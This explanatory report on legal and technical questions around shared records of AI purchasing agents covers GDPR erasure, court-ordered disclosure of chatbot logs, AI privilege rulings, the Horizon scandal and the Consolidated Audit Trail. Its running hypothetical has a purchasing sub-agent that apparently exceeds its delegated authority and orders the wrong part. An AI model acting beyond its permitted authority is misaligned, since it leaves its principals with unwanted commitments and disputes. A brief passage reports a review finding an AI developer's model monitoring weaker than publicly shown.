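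Many rivals joined anyway. ABI Research reports that five of the six largest carriers were using TradeLens by mid-2019, and that it covered more than half of the world's container volume. But Hapag-Lloyd and another large carrier, Ocean Network Express, completed their integration only in June 2021, so some of the carriers counted in 2019 had probably only committed to join.

Maersk (2022) announced in November that the platform would close. The technology worked, but the platform had not gained the industry-wide collaboration it needed or become commercially viable. The announcement doesn't mention distrust of Maersk. Distrust may have slowed adoption, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the largest carriers had signed up. A neutral owner might have had the same trouble paying for the platform.

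TradeLens was due to go offline by the end of March 2023, less than five years after its launch. If a company in England had kept its only evidence about a 2018 shipment on the platform, it could have lost that evidence before the six-year limit for contract claims had passed. A company that joins a shared platform should therefore keep its own copy of the records from the start, including the signatures, proofs and public keys needed to verify them.

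### Who answers for the personal data

The bearings record contains the buyer's name, decisions and working times. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), these are personal data, even though the record is about a purchase. The organisation that decides why and how to process such data is the controller. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

Two or more organisations can be joint controllers. The leading case is *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), which concerned an advertising association whose rules specified how members should store and share a coded string of each internet user's consent choices. The Court of Justice of the EU held that such an association is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps to determine the purposes and means. It can be a joint controller without access to the data,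 but it isn't automatically responsible for what others do with the data later.

A trade association that wrote binding rules for storing and exchanging agents' records could therefore be responsible for the buyer's data without seeing a record. The manufacturer and the distributor would probably be joint controllers of any record they jointly decided to keep. If the distributor later used that record on its own initiative to profile the buyer's negotiating habits, the manufacturer would not automatically share responsibility for the profiling.

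Joint controllers have to agree who does what, but the buyer can exercise GDPR rights against either of them. A clause naming the distributor as the only controller would not settle the matter, because a regulator looks at who actually makes the decisions.

The companies could reduce what they share by replacing the buyer's name with a code, a form of pseudonymisation. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The Board passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form.

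However, the court held that the agency had to tell commenters about the transfer because the agency itself could identify them when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could. The case arose under the parallel rules for EU institutions, but by the same reasoning the manufacturer would have to tell the buyer that records might go to the distributor. The code would make little difference to the distributor's own legal position if its sales staff already knew who bought bearings for the manufacturer.

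EU lawmakers are considering changes to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

### Deleting an entry but keeping its hash

A tamper-evident log exposes deletions, while the GDPR requires companies to erase personal data once they no longer have a lawful reason to keep it. Emirdag's draft doesn't resolve this conflict. It forbids the custodian from deleting admitted records, but leaves the custodian to work out how to handle erasure requests.

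The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the problem for blockchains in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) advise companies to keep personal data off the chain and to prefer chains that only approved members can join. A company can't refuse to delete personal data on the grounds that deletion is technically impossible. If it didn't plan for deletion, it may have to delete the whole blockchain.

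Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected during the consultation that the draft was disconnected from how blockchains operate. The EDPB (2026) lists erasure among the recurring concerns in the responses, but it kept the warning about deleting a whole chain in the final guidelines. It recommends designing the system so that a company can make the data anonymous. A company that doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes should consider another tool.

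In the bearings log, the manufacturer could combine the buyer's approval, m, with a long random value, r, and put only the hash in the chain:

c = H(r ‖ m)

The manufacturer would keep the approval m and the value r in an ordinary database. Later entries depend on c but not directly on m, so the manufacturer could delete the approval without breaking the chain. The remaining data would determine what anyone could still prove.

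| What remains | What it can prove | Whether it could identify the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, random value and hash | What the approval said, and that nobody has changed it | Yes |
| Random value and hash | The approval's wording, but only if someone guesses it or has a copy | Possibly, by trying every name on a staff list |
| Hash only | That an entry existed at that point in the log | It should not, if nobody kept a copy and no other identifiers remain |

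The EDPB also treats the hash as personal data as long as either the approval or the random value exists. Once the manufacturer has deleted both, the hash still preserves the log's sequence but no longer proves that the buyer approved £10,000.

The GDPR allows this by exempting data that a company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The manufacturer could keep the approval until the deadline for suing has passed, restrict access in the meantime, and then delete it along with the random value. It would have to justify that period, because the EDPB doesn't accept the lifetime of a blockchain as a retention period by default.

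If the record contains a mistake, such as the wrong buyer's name, the company can sometimes correct it in a later entry and keep the original. In other cases, it will have to erase the original.

Erasure also has to cover data outside the chain. The order may show an agent's identifier and the time of each action, and if that agent works for only one buyer, these details could still identify the buyer after the name is erased. The distributor may have its own copy of the approval, so the manufacturer would normally have to tell it about the erasure. The manufacturer would also have to delete the session on its agent platform, which may otherwise keep the approval indefinitely.

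## Who may inspect the record?

By the time the bearings dispute reaches an arbitrator, several parties want to read the record. The distributor wants to see the buyer's approval, the manufacturer's insurer wants to know whether the policy covers the loss, and the buyer, whom the manufacturer now blames, wants to check what the record contains about them. A company that holds a record can generally refuse access unless a contract, statute or court order requires it.

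| Who asks | What access rests on | What it covers | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The supply agreement | The entries the agreement lists | The other company, for anything else |
| Internal auditor | Authority from the company's board | The company's own records | Senior managers, in practice |
| External auditor | Statute and the audit contract | Records that bear on the accounts | Other companies, for their own records |
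| Regulator | Statute | Records within its remit | The company, if a court agrees that the request goes too far |
| Court | Its own order | Relevant records, including those of outsiders | The holder, for privileged material |
| Insurer | The policy and insurance law | Facts that bear on the risk or the claim | The customer, at the risk of losing cover |
| Person named in the record | Data protection law | Their own personal data | The controller, on limited grounds |

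If the supply agreement doesn't mention inspection, the distributor has to bring a claim before it can see the manufacturer's internal entries. An arbitrator can then order either company to produce its entries. But the manufacturer's model provider is not a party to the arbitration, so the distributor would usually need a court's help to get the provider's copy.

An internal auditor can read almost all of one side's records, but works for the company whose conduct is in question. External auditors have firmer rights under the UK's Companies Act 2006, which lets them see a company's books at any time and require its staff to explain them. They would use those rights to check whether the manufacturer owes £8,400, but not to assess whether its agent negotiated well.

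Regulators' powers to inspect records depend on the industry. The AI Act lets authorities request logs of high-risk systems, and the SEC can demand a US broker's books. A tax authority could ask for the bearings invoice, but no regulator has a general remit over the messages between two purchasing systems.

An insurer has the most influence before it sells a policy. In the UK, a business must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, which could include a log full of blocked orders. After a loss, the policy usually requires the business to cooperate with the insurer. Neither duty binds the distributor, so the manufacturer's insurer may see only half the record.

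The buyer can use the GDPR to request a copy of their personal data and should normally receive it within a month. The copy would include the approval recorded in the buyer's name but not the manufacturer's bargaining strategy, and the company can withhold parts that would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

### How a lawsuit overrode OpenAI's deletion policy

A court can let litigants inspect records that their holder had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train ChatGPT, and they wanted users' conversations as evidence of what the chatbot had reproduced. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all its output logs. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, OpenAI objected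 that this broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, pointing out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings.

The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the dispute over handing chats to the publishers continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the publishers sought a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. This was a small fraction of the "tens of billions" of logs that OpenAI stores, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

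OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Chats that contained no copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, so a search for copies would have left out relevant evidence.

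The judges relied on two protections for users. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from every chat, and a protective order limited who could read the chats, with some material restricted to the lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports Wang's finding that OpenAI had not shown why this combination was inadequate. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's ruling that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

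The sample excluded ChatGPT's business customers and all API customers, so it would not have contained a purchasing agent's messages. But OpenAI said in June 2025 that the earlier order to keep logs covered API customers without zero data retention. A lawsuit between other parties could therefore have preserved the manufacturer's prompts for months after their usual deletion date.

Removing names would also protect companies less than it protects most individuals, because a message offering 4,000 bearings with a 20 mm bore at £8,400 might identify both companies to anyone in the trade. Companies that write deletion periods into a supply agreement should expect that a court order could override them, and should require each side to tell the other when such an order arrives.

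### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. In the US, the related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A purchasing agent's ordinary log would rarely qualify for either protection, because the agent was buying parts and nobody was seeking legal advice. It is harder to tell whether either applies once the manufacturer refuses to pay and its staff start asking an AI system about the dispute.

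In the best-known ruling so far, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could read documents a defendant had created with an AI. Bradley Heppner, who was charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, and the FBI found 31 of the resulting documents when it searched his home. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose users' data, and that Heppner had not acted on his lawyers' instructions.

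A Michigan federal court reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It held that a plaintiff without a lawyer did not waive work-product protection by using AI tools to work on her case, because such platforms are "tools, not persons". Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes both decisions as applications of existing doctrine. The decisions can be reconciled, since Heppner had lawyers who hadn't directed the work, while the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own lawyer.

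Neither decision binds other courts. AALRR's *Court Rules Client’s AI Communications Were Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), an August note by a California law firm, treats *Heppner* as guidance rather than binding law in California. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business-grade services. That seems right for the point about lawyers' instructions but less certain where the provider's contract guarantees confidentiality.

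Suppose that, before calling a lawyer, the manufacturer's purchasing manager asks a chatbot whether the sub-agent exceeded its authority. The distributor could probably obtain that conversation in a US court. The manufacturer would be in a stronger position to withhold the analysis if its lawyers had commissioned it.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows the danger of one side controlling a record that the other can't inspect. Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system used in Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were prosecuted using figures from this software, which had serious faults. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those prosecutions.

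Fujitsu held the detailed audit data, and the Post Office obtained extracts by sending it audit record queries. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) describes these queries. The contract allowed a limited number a year, and Fujitsu charged for more. Subpostmasters had no such arrangement and depended on the Post Office, their accuser, to request the data. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it noted in many of the cases that the Post Office appeared never to have obtained the data.

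Fighting the Post Office without that evidence could be ruinous. Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch, represented himself in court and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely. In the older version of Horizon, some of these could appear under the subpostmaster's identifier. In 2015, the Post Office was still publicly denying that anyone could change transactions once a branch had recorded them. The High Court established the truth only in 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters. A hash chain detects edits to existing entries, so it would not have exposed these insertions, which were new entries under the wrong name. To detect them, subpostmasters would have needed a signing key that Fujitsu didn't hold,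 or their own copy of what the branch had sent.

English law made the imbalance worse. Prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. In 1999, Parliament removed that requirement, and courts began to presume that a computer had worked correctly unless evidence showed otherwise, as Computer Weekly explains. The Post Office had lobbied for the change. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office told the Law Commission that prosecutions would be difficult without such a presumption.

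A defendant could rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Green argues in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that the courts share the blame, because Post Office lawyers used secret hearings to argue that disclosing material about Horizon was against the public interest.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, and in 2025 the government consulted on software evidence in criminal cases. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform later that year. By then, a fault in the courts' own case software had caused evidence to disappear from view, which was another example of the problem.

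English courts can apply the same presumption in civil cases. If the manufacturer relied on its purchasing log in an English court, the distributor might have to find some evidence of a fault before the manufacturer had to prove that the system worked. The supply agreement could reverse this by giving a company's log no weight as evidence unless the company hands over the underlying data, including administrators' entries, at a price fixed in advance.

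### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options, is the fullest precedent for a record shared across rival firms. Exchanges and brokers report when each order originated, where it went, and whether it was changed, cancelled or completed. A subsidiary of FINRA, the brokers' regulator, links these reports into a history of each order.

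Regulators previously had to assemble such histories from separate databases. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that this was slow and prone to error, partly because the databases lacked common linking fields. Companies trying to join two agents' logs would have the same problem. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build a common system, the CAT, in 2012, but it was not complete until 2024, even though the SEC could compel everyone to take part.

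The CAT's designers expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it received more than ten times as many in 2024, at 154 trillion events. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the system would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. At the 2024 volume, that is about $1.60 per million events, so recording a single order costs almost nothing and the expense comes from the volume. Cost-cutting reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

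Staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may query the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for regulatory purposes. A broker reports its own orders but can't look up a rival's. The exchanges compete with each other, so the arrangement depends on their regulatory staff not passing what they see to their commercial colleagues.

The CAT was originally supposed to identify the customer behind each order. The American Securities Association, an industry group, argued in a comment to the SEC that collecting personal data in this way violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

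The SEC removed the personal details in stages. It dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, then most names and addresses in 2025, and made the changes permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers through a coded identifier, but they have to ask a broker to learn who the customer is.

The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan in July 2025 but left the database running. The plan had let the exchanges pass the full cost to brokers and their customers, and Katten notes that the SEC had not updated its economic analysis to account for this. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that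 the SEC replaced the plan with a two-year arrangement in which, for each trade, the exchange or other regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC again in March 2026, with the support of another trade group, as SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) records.

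On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now. The exchanges' future access is less clear, and Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for all the self-regulating bodies. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

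The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to retain the logs that prove it. Two companies could adopt this requirement cheaply, and it would help an arbitrator decide whether the manufacturer had withdrawn the sub-agent's permission before or after the order arrived.

### The case against wide access

The American Securities Association's president, Chris Iacovella, has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The worry is partly about the number of people with access. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the system has to support at least 3,000 users at once. If each of 3,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the data in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misuse would be:

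1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With ten users, it would be about 1%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but the number of readers clearly matters.

Randall also describes an actual lapse involving a different SEC database. An employee opened the file of an active investigation from home without authorisation and let her adult son look at it. He posted a screenshot on X. Encryption would not have helped, because the employee already had a working login.

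Removing names, as the SEC did, makes a theft less damaging to individuals but does not protect companies' prices and quantities. The manufacturer and the distributor can reduce that risk by each keeping its own records and answering specific requests, so that a thief who breaks into one company gets only that company's part. This is slower, and it gives the company that receives a request a chance to obstruct it.

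Wide access can also let companies use the record to monitor staff. The entries that could clear the buyer of blame also show how long that person spent on each of 200 approvals a day and when they stopped for lunch. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring performance. Elsewhere, the companies could limit inspection to named disputes and forbid using the record for appraisals.

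This objection is a good reason to stop managers from browsing the record, but a much weaker reason to deny access to someone accused on the basis of it. Horizon's subpostmasters suffered because they could see too little of the system's data. If the manufacturer disciplines the buyer over the order, the buyer should get the original entries about the approval, not the manufacturer's summary of them.

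Secrets are harder to protect once a person has read them. A distributor's lawyer who learns the manufacturer's £9,000 limit during a dispute can't forget it when the next contract is negotiated. Courts therefore restrict some documents to outside lawyers, which works best if those lawyers don't also advise the client on prices.

### Four ways to allocate access

Encryption can restrict a record to a named reader, but the companies still have to decide who may read it and when. They have four main options, which they can combine.

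| Design | How it would work for the bearings order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on need | The distributor sees the order and the delegation, and only the arbitrator sees the full approval | A company can put an awkward entry in the most restricted tier |
| Sealed record | Nobody outside the manufacturer reads its internal entries unless a payment is 30 days late | Nobody knows whether the contents are complete until the seal is broken |
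| Independent examiner | An expert reads everything and reports only whether the order was within the limit | The companies can't check the expert's reasoning |
| Inspection log | Each reader has to give a name and a reason, which both companies can see | It records misuse but doesn't prevent it |

The CAT already has tiers of access. Regulators can see trades directly but have to ask a broker for a customer's name. Two companies sharing a record would need someone to decide which entries belong in which tier. If each company classifies its own entries, the other should be able to challenge its choices before the arbitrator.

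For a sealed record, the companies could encrypt the internal entries and divide the key so that any two of three people can rebuild it. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 does this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The manufacturer's software picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates three points on the line y = 7 + 5x:

- The manufacturer gets (1, 12).
- The distributor gets (2, 17).
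- The arbitrator gets (3, 22).

If the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, the distributor and the arbitrator can draw the line through their two points and follow it back to x = 0, where y is 7. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. The mathematics doesn't enforce the 30-day trigger, so the manufacturer has to trust the arbitrator not to open the record early.

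An independent examiner protects secrets best, because the distributor learns only the conclusion. But an examiner asked only whether £8,400 was within the limit would not mention that the sub-agent had ordered the wrong part. OpenAI's offer to search its own logs had a similar weakness, and it also left the search to a party in the case. The examiner should be independent of both companies and free to report anything relevant to the dispute.

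Access to the full material can change an examiner's conclusion. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that judgement without publishing the examples.

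A log of inspections suits all of these arrangements, as long as the people it covers can't edit it. It may also give the buyer some protection. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to learn when and why their data was consulted, but generally not which employee consulted it.

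The inspection log can itself reveal a company's legal strategy. If the distributor's lawyers open the delegation record three times in one afternoon, the manufacturer can guess what they plan to argue. The companies could have the arbitrator hold the log during a dispute and release it afterwards.
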